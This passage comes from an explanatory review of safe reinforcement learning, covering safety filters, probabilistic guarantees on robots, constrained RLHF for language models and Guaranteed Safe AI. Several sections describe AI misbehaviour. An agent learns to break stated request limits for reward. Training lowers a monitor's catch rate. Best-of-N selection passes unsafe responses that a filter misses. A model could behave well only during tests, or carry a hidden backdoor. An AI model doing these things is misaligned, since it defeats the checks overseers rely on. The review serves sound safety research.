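The dual policy reduced violations wherever there was much room for improvement. The clearest case is PointGoal, because results on PointPush and Hopper varied so much between runs that the averages could differ by chance. On four navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues also compared the network's estimates with what happened afterwards, and the errors were smaller with the dual policy. This supports their explanation that the dual policy works by improving the estimates.

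A test of how often to use the dual policy gave some further support. There were fewer violations when the policy became active at 90% safe states than at 95% or 98%. Violations rose sharply at 50%, mostly because of one task. This may be because the data then differed too much from the main policy's own behaviour.

Even the best results include some violations. An average of 0.09 unsafe steps per episode on PointGoal means that up to 9% of episodes could contain one. The remedy also requires causing accidents on purpose, so Yang and colleagues intend it only for training in a simulator. The network can learn only about the kinds of accident that the simulator reproduces.

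### Action aliasing

Many filters replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, a step called projection. If a robot may drive at no more than 1 m/s, for example, the filter turns proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 m/s into 1 m/s. All three then earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that 1.5 is closer to a good choice than 5. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

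The filter's effect on learning depends on where the programmer puts it. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that follows each proposed action. A perfect critic would give the same prediction for 1.5, 2 and 5 m/s because the filter limits all three to the same speed, so training would not lower the policy's proposal. Real critics make errors, and their predictions may still favor lower proposals.

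If the filter is part of the policy, training must calculate how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes. When the proposed action is above the speed limit, the executed action does not change, so the slope is exactly zero however good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm in this case, even though they prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether or not the filter is part of the policy.

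They tested this with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always chooses the same action in the same state. The next table shows the average reward on four tasks, where numbers closer to zero are better. The last two columns show results with added penalties for proposing actions far from the safe ones, using the best of several penalty settings.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | In environment, with penalty | In policy, with penalty |
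|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, putting the filter in the policy gave worse results, as expected, on every task except the pendulum, the simplest of the four. When the filter was in the policy, adding penalties improved the results on all four tasks, which suggests that aliasing had caused much of the difference. However, training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long.

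The theory also predicts that the position of the filter makes no difference to learning in A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions at random and estimates the value of states instead of actions. Moving the filter left the average rewards identical to two decimal places on all four tasks. This is a much stricter test than the one with TD3, where the theory did not predict the size of the difference.

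The theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns the highest reward possible with a safety filter, so it still holds when action aliasing prevents an agent from reaching that reward.

Aliasing can also produce a policy that depends heavily on its filter. On the quadrotor task, the filter in the environment corrected the policy's actions about 194 times per episode after ordinary TD3 training, and the strongest penalty reduced this to 46. The drone stayed safe in both cases, but a policy that needs correcting so often would offer little protection if the filter were wrong.

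### A car that brakes less well than expected

Suppose the filter for the car assumes braking at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can manage only 4 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the filter waits until the last moment it considers safe, 33.3 m from the wall. The car now needs 50 m to stop. Its speed v at the wall follows from

v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 33.3 ≈ 133,

so it hits the wall at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h. The filter did exactly what its proof required, and every action that it allowed was safe according to its model.

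Small errors matter more than one might expect. In general, the impact speed is the initial speed multiplied by √(1 − actual braking/assumed braking).

| Actual braking | Shortfall | Distance needed | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0% | 33.3 m | 0 |
| 5.94 m/s² | 1% | 33.7 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 5.4 m/s² | 10% | 37.0 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 33% | 50.0 m | 11.5 m/s |

A 10% shortfall in braking force leaves the car with almost a third of its original speed when it reaches the wall. A delay has a similar effect. If the brakes work perfectly but start a tenth of a second late, the car hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s. The filter could detect weak braking as soon as it began, but the brakes would already be fully applied.

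Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying agents with the most permissive filter available. In the car example, such a filter waits until the last possible moment to brake, which leaves no room for error in the model. Their definition of the safe set does account for uncertainty that the model includes. If the model allows for braking as weak as 4 m/s², the filter starts to brake 50 m from the wall. This extra caution makes the car stop 16.7 m short of the wall on a dry road, but on ice that allows only 3 m/s², the car still hits the wall at 10 m/s.

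## A humanoid robot and a drone trained with a probabilistic guarantee

The experiments so far used only simulated robots. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a safety bound for a training method and run the trained policies on two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The method, RSGF-RL, is named after the "robust safe gradient flow" it is based on. Like CPO, it is designed to limit the expected cost of every policy produced during training, and it needs no model of how the robot moves.

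### Staying close to the reward gradient

Let V be a policy's expected cost minus the cost limit, so that a safe policy has V ≤ 0. Let g be the reward gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises expected reward fastest. An algorithm with no constraint would move the parameters along g. RSGF-RL looks for the direction x closest to g that satisfies

αV + ∇V·x + (β/2)‖x‖² ≤ 0,

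and moves the parameters by hx, where h is the step size. ∇V is the gradient of expected cost, so ∇V·x predicts how fast cost will rise in direction x. The engineer chooses the positive numbers α and β.

When the policy's cost is below the limit, αV is negative, so the predicted cost can rise somewhat. At the limit it must not rise, and above the limit it must fall. The β term requires a larger margin for longer steps, where the prediction is less accurate.

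If V and ∇V are exact and the step size is small enough, one update uses up at most a fraction αh of the remaining margin. For the drone, α = 0.1 and h = 0.15, so this fraction is 1.5%, and a policy whose expected cost is 2 below the limit would still be at least 1.97 below it after an update. If the policy starts above the limit, each update shrinks the excess by at least the fraction αh. For the humanoid, α = 0.00002 and h = 0.5, so the fraction is 0.001%, and the guaranteed reduction over about 6,000 updates is only about 6% of the initial excess.

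In the code, PPO proposes each policy update. If the update satisfies the condition, the algorithm applies it unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest direction that satisfies the condition. This resembles a safety filter, except that it checks changes to the policy instead of single actions. If no direction satisfies the condition, the algorithm takes a recovery step, as CPO does.

### Proposition 2

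The algorithm has to estimate V and ∇V from N episodes under the current policy. Proposition 2 says that if the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ every policy over the next K updates satisfies

V ≤ b + ε + (√p·b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

Here b is the bias of the cost estimate, meaning the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b′ is the largest bias in any component of the estimated gradient. The policy has p parameters, and L measures how quickly ∇V changes with them. The engineer can make the sampling error ε as small as needed by making N large enough. The violation is therefore limited to an amount that depends on bias plus an amount that shrinks with more episodes.

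The chance of failure δ applies to each update, so it adds up. With δ = 0.001, the guarantee is empty after 1,000 updates.

The main condition on the number of episodes is

N ≥ 2pG² ln(4p/δ) / ε²,

where G is the largest value that any component of one episode's gradient estimate can take. Suppose the policy has 100,000 parameters, G is 1, ε is 0.1, and the engineer accepts a 5% chance of failure over 1,000 updates. Then δ is 0.00005, the logarithm is about 22.8, and

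N ≥ 2 × 100,000 × 22.8 / 0.01 ≈ 460 million episodes for each update.

A policy with 100,000 parameters is realistic, since the squatting policy has about 164,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. Almost all of the episodes are needed to estimate the gradient, because the proof divides the permitted error among its 100,000 components, and each must be accurate to within about 0.0003. Estimating the cost to within 0.1 would take only about 2,300 episodes if an episode's cost never exceeded 1.

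The next table shows what the experiments used.

| Task | Safety constraint | Samples per update | Length of each sample | Updates (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 4,096 | 0.48 s | 6,000 |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 4,096 | 0.48 s | 8,000 |
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, balance over the feet | 2,048 | 0.64 s | 8,000 |
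| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 8,192 | 0.24 s | 4,000 |

For squatting, the formula requires 460 million full episodes, about 110,000 times the number of samples the algorithm had, and each sample was only a short segment of a 10-second episode. One update with that many episodes would take nearly 400 times as much simulated experience as the whole squatting run.

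Even with no bias, the formulas permit an excess of about 2,800 with the drone's 8,192 samples. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous. With 460 million episodes, the permitted excess would fall to 0.15, still about 30 times the drone's cost limit of 0.005. More data would not remove the effect of bias, and an error of 0.001 in every component of the gradient would by itself permit an excess of 0.5.

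The humanoid's tiny α makes its bound much looser. Even with 460 million episodes per update and no bias, the bound allows an excess of at least 250. A sharper form of the proposition, which accounts for the number of updates so far, gives about 15 at the end of the squatting run, where the limit is 0.02.

Mestres and colleagues suggest lowering the cost limit by the permitted excess when exact safety is required. With these numbers, the limit would become negative, so no policy could meet it.

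### Two earlier versions

The same gap appeared earlier with a much smaller policy. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a target in a room with five obstacles. Its policy had 800 parameters, for which the 2026 formula would require about 2.9 million episodes per update under the assumptions above. They used 100 episodes. During training, 99.96% of the policies were safe by the algorithm's own estimate of their cost. CPO reached 99.88%, and a Lagrangian method reached 27% or 85%, depending on the starting value of its penalty weight.

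They also varied the number of episodes per update. With only 10, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe, and with 400, none were. More episodes made training safer, as the theory predicted, but the robot needed far fewer than the theory called for.

The second version saves data by reusing episodes from earlier policies, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The proof in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) relies on unbiased estimates, but the navigation test kept all weights between 0.8 and 1.2, which introduces bias. The robot learned in far fewer updates with this restriction than without it. The 2026 theorem allows biased estimates, so it can cover restrictions like this one, but the bias adds terms to its bound.

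### From expected cost to the chance of a violation

In the 2026 experiments, Mestres and colleagues aimed to keep the chance of any violation in an episode below 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. RSGF-RL can constrain that probability directly, but they found that learning tended to stall when it did, possibly because a signal that records only whether an episode failed is too sparse. They instead constrained the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, with a small extra penalty near the edge of the safe set.

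Without discounting, this constraint would ensure the intended probability, but the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. For a humanoid episode of 500 steps, the formula of Mestres and colleagues then gives an upper bound of about 300% on the chance of a violation, which guarantees nothing. An unsafe step at the end counts for less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a policy could meet the constraint even if the robot fell over late in most episodes.

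### Violation rates in simulation

The training curves show the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation, averaged over five seeds. This share was much lower for RSGF-RL than for PPO on all four tasks. Rewards were comparable in walking and drone flight, although PPO reached a higher return with the drone by being less safe.

For the humanoid, this comparison mostly shows that the constraint has an effect, because ordinary PPO had no safety constraint to respect. The squatting task provides a harder test:

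- CPO had more violations than RSGF-RL and also performed worse.
- PPO-Lagrangian had more violations and performed about equally well.
- PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as RSGF-RL on both measures, provided the penalty had a suitable weight.

The last result matters most for judging the theorem, because PPO with a penalty has no safety guarantee. Mestres and colleagues make the usual objection that the right weight for a fixed penalty is hard to know in advance. In the drone task, PPO already had safety penalties, and raising them made training unstable. They concede that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer.

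RSGF-RL's own settings needed little tuning for the drone, but α was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid, so an engineer cannot simply copy the settings from one robot to another.

### What happened on the real robots

Mestres and colleagues transferred the policies to the robots without further training. To prepare the policies for differences between the simulator and reality, they had varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors when training the humanoid, and thrust, drag, delays and other factors when training the drone. The real drone avoided obstacles, including two that approached it, and stayed inside the arena. The humanoid carried out whole-body movements.

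These demonstrations show that the policies can work outside the simulator, but they do not include a violation rate. Supporting the drone's 5% target at 95% confidence would take 59 consecutive flights without a violation. The humanoid's 10% target would take 29 such episodes.

Proposition 2 would not cover the real robots even if all its premises held, because V is the expected cost in the environment that produced the training episodes, which here was a simulator. A policy could be unsafe on a real floor more slippery than any in training without contradicting the proposition.

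### What the theorem contributed

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theory's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size. Learned cost estimates and repeated PPO updates also introduced biases for which they have no tight bounds. In the crawling task, the height limit became stricter during training, while the proposition assumes a fixed constraint. They report that the policies were safer in practice than the loose guarantees implied.

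The evidence that the trained policies are safe therefore comes from the simulated violation rates rather than the theorem. About 300 simulated episodes without a violation would support a claim that a finished policy's violation rate is at most 1%, while the theorem requires hundreds of millions of episodes for each update. The theorem covers every policy produced during training, but that matters much less in a simulator, where an unsafe policy hurts nobody.

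The theory did help shape the algorithm. The condition on x comes from an analysis of how to keep every policy safe when the estimates are exact, and it lets the algorithm adjust the balance between reward and cost at each update. The squatting results suggest that this saves the engineer from searching for the right penalty, but not that it makes the final policy safer than a successful search would.

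The bound also shows where the remaining risk comes from. For example, better gradient estimates should help more than better cost estimates, and beyond some point only reducing bias will help. Engineers can test such predictions even when the bound's numerical value is useless. The 2025 experiment with 10 to 400 episodes is a small test of this kind, but the 2026 paper has no equivalent test for the humanoid or the drone.

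### Guarantees for the move out of the simulator

Other researchers have tried to prove something about the transfer itself. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train one policy in 2,048 varied simulations. A second network learns to summarise each environment as a short list of numbers, based on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. After deployment, this network works out which kind of environment the agent is in, and the policy adapts. Their theorem states that

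expected cost ≤ d + L_c × (expected error in the summary),

where L_c measures how strongly cost depends on that error. The error shrinks as real data arrive. Until then, the agent chooses actions according to the more expensive outcomes it predicts, which lowers cost at some loss of reward.

The proof assumes that the real environment falls within the range of the simulated ones. Han and Feng also use simulations to estimate L_c and how much caution is needed. If none of the simulators included ice, these estimates would not account for it.

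The method was tested in new simulated environments that lay outside the training range to varying degrees, so the tests went beyond the main assumption. The table shows the average cost.

| Method | PointGoal2 (limit 10) | Driving (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.86 | 16.80 |
| SPiDR (penalises states where simulators disagree) | 11.20 | 18.53 |
| Varied simulations only | 35.92 | 21.58 |
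| One standard simulation | 29.62 | 30.98 |

The cost stayed within the limit even though the assumption did not hold. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how far a real environment could differ before the method failed.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that does not rely on the simulator for safety. Dejavu starts with a policy that already operates safely in the real environment. It trains a possible replacement in simulation, then estimates the replacement's real-world cost from episodes recorded under the current policy. If the replacement is twice as likely as the current policy to take a recorded sequence of actions, the cost that follows counts double. Dejavu deploys the replacement only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. A poor simulator produces replacements that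 fail this test or need more data to pass it, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee covers an unlimited number of policy replacements. In the experiments, the chance that any deployed policy would ever exceed the limit was at most 10%. The first policy accounted for 2.5%, and all later tests together accounted for at most 7.5%, however many there were. Proposition 2 allows the same chance of failure at every update, so its guarantee holds for only a limited number of updates.

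Dejavu also needs far less data than Proposition 2 requires, because it estimates one average cost and no gradient. Suppose each step costs at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the limit is 10 and the replacement's true cost is 9. If no weight exceeds 2 and the weighted costs don't vary too much, the first test needs roughly 1,500 to 3,000 real episodes on average, according to Tangri and Calliess's formulas.

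The condition on the weights is hard to meet. A replacement policy that is 5% more likely than the current one to take each of 100 recorded actions has a weight of about 131. Dejavu cuts off weights above a chosen maximum, which can make a dangerous policy look safer than it is, so the proof assumes that no weight exceeds the maximum. Training the replacement to stay close to the current policy makes this assumption more plausible but slows improvement.

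Dejavu met its guarantee on three benchmarks with 20 runs each and earned more reward than the other safe methods. CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. Twenty runs are a limited check on a 10% guarantee, since a method with a true failure rate of 20% would still fail at most twice about a fifth of the time. The "real" environments were also simulations, and the training simulators were deliberately designed to be easier.

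None of these studies measured violations on a physical robot and compared them with a proven bound. *SLowRL* (2026) comes closer on measurement, though its abstract mentions no theorem. It adjusts simulator-trained policies directly on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and uses a recovery policy to enforce safety while the robot practises jumping and trotting. In tests that included the real robot, it had almost no safety violations and took 46.5% less time than ordinary PPO.

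## Constrained training of language models

Researchers who train language models under a cost limit usually learn the cost from human judgements, because nobody has a formula for whether text is harmful, whereas a program can compute a humanoid robot's cost from the height of its body. Any guarantee for the language model then applies to the learned cost, which may differ from actual harm.

### The response as an action

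Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred responses higher. The language model is the policy. In the usual formulation, an episode has one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and all the text so far as the state.

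Adding a cost limit to either version makes it a CMDP. A cost model or a fixed rule scores harm, and the Lagrangian method balances that score against the reward.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe *Safe RLHF* as the first method to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful responses had positive costs and harmless ones had negative costs.

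Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average cost stay below a chosen level. Because harmless responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. If harmful responses instead had a cost of 1 and all others had a cost of 0, the average would equal the share of harmful responses.

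Dai and colleagues applied the method three times, starting from the model Alpaca-7B. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In GPT-4's comparisons, the adjustable penalty weight also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights.

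The fall in harmful responses is good evidence because people, rather than the cost model used in training, judged the responses. But some evaluation prompts came from the same rounds of attacks that supplied training prompts, so new kinds of attack might succeed more often. The paper has no theorem that bounds violations.

### Guarantees for a learned cost

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, add such a theorem. Their method, CS-RLHF, subtracts a fixed penalty weight λ times the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if

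λ ≥ R/ε,

where R is the largest possible size of a reward. With this λ, exceeding the limit by more than ε would lose more in penalties than a policy could gain in reward. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, the possible gain is up to 2R, so λ may have to be twice as large.

Pandit and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. For rewards between 0 and 10 and an ε of 0.01, the theorem requires a weight λ of at least 1,000. They used a moderate weight, which they chose by trying several values, and their algorithm doesn't use R. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which PPO does not ensure.

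Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use a guarantee that is much easier to meet. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the rest under a deliberately strict cost limit, and then tests the trained model on the prompts it set aside. It returns the model only if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit,

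where m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs and t depends on the permitted failure probability δ. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". With 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the added margin is only about 0.1. Like Dejavu, the method for moving policies out of a simulator, HC-RLHF needs little data because it estimates a single average.

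The proof assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%. But every trained model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

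A more basic problem is that a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. HC-RLHF's cost model learned only from comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well but could turn a "safe" model into an "unsafe" one. The guarantee that average cost is below zero therefore does not imply any particular rate of harmful responses.

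Other recent results concern the optimisation itself. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that an algorithm designed to reduce oscillation brings the final policy close to the best solution, without averaging over training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate a penalty weight for choosing among complete responses from a model whose parameters stay fixed. This weight solves the problem of choosing responses under a limit on expected cost, but they call using it to choose individual tokens a heuristic. Neither result ensures that the cost scores are correct.

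### Limiting how often safety gets worse

Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task can make it less safe, especially if the new training data include harmful examples. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) try to prevent this by limiting how much the model's loss increases on 5,000 prompts with safe responses. The loss on a response rises as the model becomes less likely to produce it. The constraint allows the loss to increase by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of these examples.

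The algorithm corrects each fine-tuning update much as RSGF-RL does for robots. Its guarantee also requires exact values, but the program estimates them from small batches, so violations remain possible.

In the main test, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab then gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier to judge the responses. The next table shows the share of harmful responses from models fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative film reviews.

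| Model | Original | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept harm close to its level before fine-tuning, as intended. But the 5% limit restricts only how many examples get worse, and between 34% and 78% of responses were still harmful. For two of the three models, the initial safety training had increased measured harm, and constrained fine-tuning preserved that increase.

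### When the monitor misses harmful outputs

A monitor is any check that flags harmful outputs, including a cost model. If it never flags a harmless output, then

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful outputs caught.

If the monitor catches 80% of harmful outputs and the measured rate is 1%, the true rate is 1.25%. If training then shifts the model's behaviour so that the monitor catches only 20%, the same measured rate means a true rate of 5%. A guarantee that the measured rate is at most 1% holds in both cases.

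Training against a monitor can cause such a shift. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are harmful at first and the monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones. The table shows two ways training could reduce the measured rate from 4% to 1%.

| | Caught | Missed | True rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| Harmless outputs replace most of those caught | 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
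| Harmful outputs that the monitor misses replace them | 1% | 4% | 5% | 20% |

The monitor's catch rate falls with training even if the model has not learned any new way to get past it. A rate measured before training is therefore likely to overestimate the rate afterwards.

Pandit and colleagues checked their cost model against human judgement on 1,000 prompts. It passed 898 of CS-RLHF's responses, and people judged 56 of these unsafe. It flagged the other 102, so it caught at most 102 of 158 harmful responses, or 65%. On responses from Safe RLHF, which was trained against a different cost model, the corresponding maximum was 75%. This fits the idea that training a language model against a monitor makes the monitor less sensitive to that model's harmful responses, but both figures are upper limits, so the true catch rate could be higher for CS-RLHF.

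The two cost models also gave different results on the same 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF. The CS-RLHF cost model classified 786 as safe, and people judged 714 of those safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe. The same limit on scores would therefore mean something quite different for each model.

### Selection can amplify a filter's mistakes

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation, in which a learned score keeps improving while real quality falls. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a similar problem in a method that involves no further training. A program generates N responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. They use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the returned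 response passes the filter but is unsafe.

In the worst case, an unsafe response that passes the filter has a higher reward than any safe one. If the model produces such a response with probability ε, the program returns one with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With ε = 0.01, this is 1% for one response, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A filter that rarely makes mistakes can therefore fail almost every time if the program generates enough responses.

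Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. They filtered responses with the safety classifier Llama Guard, ranked them with the reward model from Safe RLHF, and measured safety with a second classifier, from the HarmBench test set. Every returned response had passed Llama Guard, but the HarmBench classifier labeled 9.1% of them unsafe with N = 1 and 13.4% with N = 256.

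With a different reward model but the same responses and filter, the rate at N = 256 fell to 6.8%. This agrees with the theory, in which the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe responses have the highest rewards. The increase with the first reward model was far smaller than in the worst case.

The paper also introduces a more cautious selection rule, with a worst-case bound on safety hacking that does not grow with N. With the second reward model, an easier case, this rule returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than the simple rule, which lacks this bound.

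### Agents with checkable rules

Some rules don't need a learned cost model because a program can check them exactly. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, as an agent on tasks with such rules. In one task, the instructions limited how many requests the agent could make to an outside service while completing computing jobs. The software didn't enforce the limit, and exceeding it let the agent finish more work. Every task had an acceptable solution that obeyed the rules, but some violation earned more reward than any such solution.

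Shen compared training on task reward alone with training that also subtracted 1 from the reward if the agent broke a rule at any point. The table shows the results for the request-limit task, with 48 attempts per model (two on each of 24 tasks).

| | Original model | After task training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation | 13 (27.1%) | 36 (75.0%) | 4 (8.3%) |
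| Attempts in which a violation beat every rule-abiding strategy | 6 (12.5%) | 34 (70.8%) | 0 |
| Average amount of work completed | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Task training made the agent more productive but much less likely to follow the rules, so measuring only completed work would have shown an improvement. Violations more profitable than any rule-abiding strategy rose to 47 of 48 attempts after 128 updates, even when tasks that rewarded violations made up only a quarter of the training data.

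In theory, if the penalty for a violation is larger than the most it can gain, obeying the rules is the best strategy. Training came close to this result, with four violations remaining in 48 attempts. None of the four earned more than the best rule-abiding strategy, so they look more like mistakes than profitable shortcuts. With so few attempts, the true violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

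Shen also tested whether safety training carried over to new mechanisms, meaning tasks with different operations and rules. The next table shows the share of attempts without a violation.

| Training tasks | Test task | Attempts per model | Original model | After task training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Releasing a product while the evidence rules change | 64 | 67% | 53% | 89% |
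| Resource limits | The same, with changing permissions as well | 64 | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Repairing software and reporting on it | Allocating a limited resource | 62 | 37% | 26% | 37% |

Safety training carried over well to the first new task and partly to the second. On the third, the safety-trained agent broke the rules exactly as often as the original model, while the task-trained agent broke them more often.

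Removing violations was also much harder than preventing them. Shen started from a model that had already learned to break the rules during task training. After further safety training, the model still broke them in 34 of 48 attempts on a set of request-limit tasks, compared with 44 after further task training.

### Premises that fail for language models

The sample-complexity theorems for CMDPs are useful only when there are few states, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Bounds for neural network policies don't depend on the number of states but can depend on the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, and with the other values from the earlier robot calculation, the data condition for RSGF-RL would require about 5 × 10¹³ responses for each update.

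Many of these theorems also assume that the algorithm is given the cost of each action or can observe it correctly. A learned cost model can underestimate the cost of some outputs, and training or selection then favours those outputs. Shen's checks avoid this problem for the rules they cover, but no such check exists for most harmful text.

The assumption that the environment stays fixed is also doubtful. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection and that rare kinds of prompt may become common. Their safety test would have to be repeated with new prompts, and an attacker could still choose prompts that the new test did not include.

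Some assumptions behind safety guarantees hold better for language models than for robots. When the concern is harmful text, a model that refuses every request is usually a safe starting policy, though a useless one. A program can also restart a conversation from any point, which the easier sample-complexity results require, and developers can discard harmful training responses before anyone reads them. These advantages weaken when an agent can use tools, because its actions may affect real systems during training or testing. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected its model Claude to the open internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

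## Guaranteed Safe AI and the weight of proofs against tests

The robots and language models in the earlier cases rarely met the premises of the theorems about them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose designing powerful AI systems so that a proof can cover the deployed system. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in such a system. Critics answer that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model of the world it uses. How much weight proofs and tests each deserve depends largely on how likely the proof's premises are to be false.

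### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including what the designers are unsure about
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

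For the warehouse robot, the world model might state that people move at up to 3 m/s in any direction and that the robot can slow down by 4 m/s every second. The specification might require the robot to stop before anyone comes within half a metre. From 2 m/s, the robot needs half a second and half a metre to stop, and a person can cover 1.5 m in that time. If the robot's sensors work and it brakes fully as soon as someone comes within 2.5 m, a short proof shows that it meets the specification.

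This world model assumes only a maximum walking speed and doesn't predict where anyone will go. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for such cautious overestimates wherever they are feasible, and want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. They accept several kinds of guarantee, the strongest of which is a proof that covers every input. Weaker ones include an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computation.

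In one common design, the powerful AI proposes a plan and a much simpler program checks it before it is carried out, as a safety filter checks single actions.

### The case against relying on tests

Developers mostly rely on testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testers can miss serious failures. Evaluators studied ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, that is cryptographically hard for anyone else to find.

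Testing also relies on an assumption, that test conditions resemble deployment. Other drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once the cars are familiar, and a powerful AI would create new situations. An AI that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept tests as evidence. They ask developers for a quantitative safety case based on experiments, theory or both. They compare AI with bridges and say that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports theory in general more than formal proof, because bridge engineers estimate loads, add generous margins and test their materials but do not prove that a bridge will stand.

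### Objections about modelling the physical world

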